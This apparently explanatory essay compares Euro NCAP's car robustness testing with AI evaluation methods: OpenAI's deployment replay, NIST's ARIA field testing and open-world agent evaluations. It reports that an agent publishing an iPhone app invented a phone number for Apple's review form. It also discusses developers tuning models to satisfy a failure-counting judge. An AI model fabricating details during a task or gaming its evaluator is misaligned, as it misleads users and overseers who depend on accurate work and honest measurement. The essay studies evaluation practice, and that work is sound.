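Euro NCAP's scores can't be converted into a failure rate in use, because they don't reflect how often drivers meet each condition. A car that passes every layer is still probably less fragile than one that fails several. OpenAI's method does produce a rate, and the comparison after release exposed the 21-fold error. Euro NCAP's rating wouldn't show if a manufacturer's clips of driving in rain had made the car look better than it is.

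Euro NCAP is more independent than OpenAI, at least for the tests it runs on a track. OpenAI chooses the conversations, runs the model, supplies the judge and publishes the results. Each could borrow from the other. Euro NCAP could forecast how much cars with different scores will reduce crashes and check the forecasts against insurers' records, and OpenAI could let an outside body draw the sample and repeat some of the judgements.

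### Field tests and long tasks in the real world

Other evaluators have people use the system or let it act in the world. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in 2024. It combines model testing, red teaming and field testing, in which people use an application much as they would in ordinary life. In one pilot task, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot.

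Using all three on the same application can show where a problem appears. If the chatbot keeps secrets in the model test but reveals an ending in casual conversation, the model test was too easy. Field testing is more practical for outsiders than replay because it doesn't require access to a developer's logs. However, participants know they are in a study and the organisers choose the tasks, so the results are closer to those of the Oxford medical trial than to records of use.

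Kapoor and colleagues (May 2026) go further with "open-world evaluations". An agent gets one long, realistic task, often involving live websites or services, and researchers read the records of what it did instead of relying on a score. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing.

In the iPhone app test, the agent published an app in Apple's App Store but needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where some login details were. Of the roughly $1,000 total cost, $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form.

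This one run shows how a conventional benchmark could underestimate or overestimate an agent. A benchmark that stopped the run when the agent lost the login details would have recorded a failure, although the agent could do more with a little help. One that checked only whether the app worked would have missed the false phone number and the wasteful checking, making the agent look more dependable than it was.

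A single run still gives little evidence of how reliable an agent is. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that these evaluations can't cleanly rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Repeating the test a year later may not help either, because the websites will have changed and the agent may find accounts of the earlier attempt online.

### Repeatability, cost and tuning

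Variation makes results harder to compare, which was a good reason for using fixed tests. Euro NCAP reduces this problem by defining each change precisely. Its score also depends on the manufacturer's claims for all the layers, and the random draw only checks those claims. If two manufacturers make honest claims, their cars' scores remain comparable even when the laboratory draws different layers. Replay is easier to repeat, because a developer can run several models on the same openings.

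Testing more variations takes more work. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* reports that the new framework has more than 1,200 variations, compared with about 600 before, and that manufacturers are struggling to find enough time for testing. AB Dynamics sells test equipment, so it has an interest in stressing the workload, but a large increase is plausible given how many combinations Euro NCAP added.

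Manufacturers may also tune their cars to the new layers, as Palao believes some did with the old tests. For a pedestrian crossing from the near side, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists nine arrangements of roadside clutter, all of which a manufacturer can build on its own track. They include two parked bicycles one metre apart, a row of four bollards and a traffic-light pole 12 cm thick.

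Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the requirements by adjusting how the car reacts to its sensors, without fitting better sensors. This could mean that cheap improvements were available all along, or that the layers are easy to satisfy without making the car much better in the dark. Their conclusion applies only to layers that a track can reproduce, and they expect weather and unusual appearance to affect sensors significantly.

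Tuning does less harm when the test covers more conditions. A car that copes with nine kinds of clutter and several walking speeds will probably cope with a tenth kind. Euro NCAP could check this by keeping a few arrangements secret and comparing their results with those for the published ones. A large difference would be evidence of tuning.

Tuning a model to a replay is harder because the openings are varied and the developer can draw new ones for every release. But a developer could still train a model to satisfy the judge that counts its failures. The forecast and the check after release would then agree but both be too low, since they use the same judge. An independent judge, or a sample marked by people, would guard against this better than more conversations would.

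### Why evaluators still need stress tests

OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a supplement to red teaming and other adversarial tests. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary requests, so it contains few attempts to plan an attack, and perhaps none by someone as persistent as the GAO's testers. Someone planning an attack may also use a temporary chat or refuse to share data, which would exclude them from the sample.

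A replay can also miss very rare but catastrophic failures, such as a model giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. A red team can look for these directly by asking for the instructions in many different ways, and a single success shows that the safeguard needs work.

Cars need stress tests for the same reason. In a perfectly representative test, hardly any pedestrians would wear reflective strips, so a car that never detected those who did could still score well.
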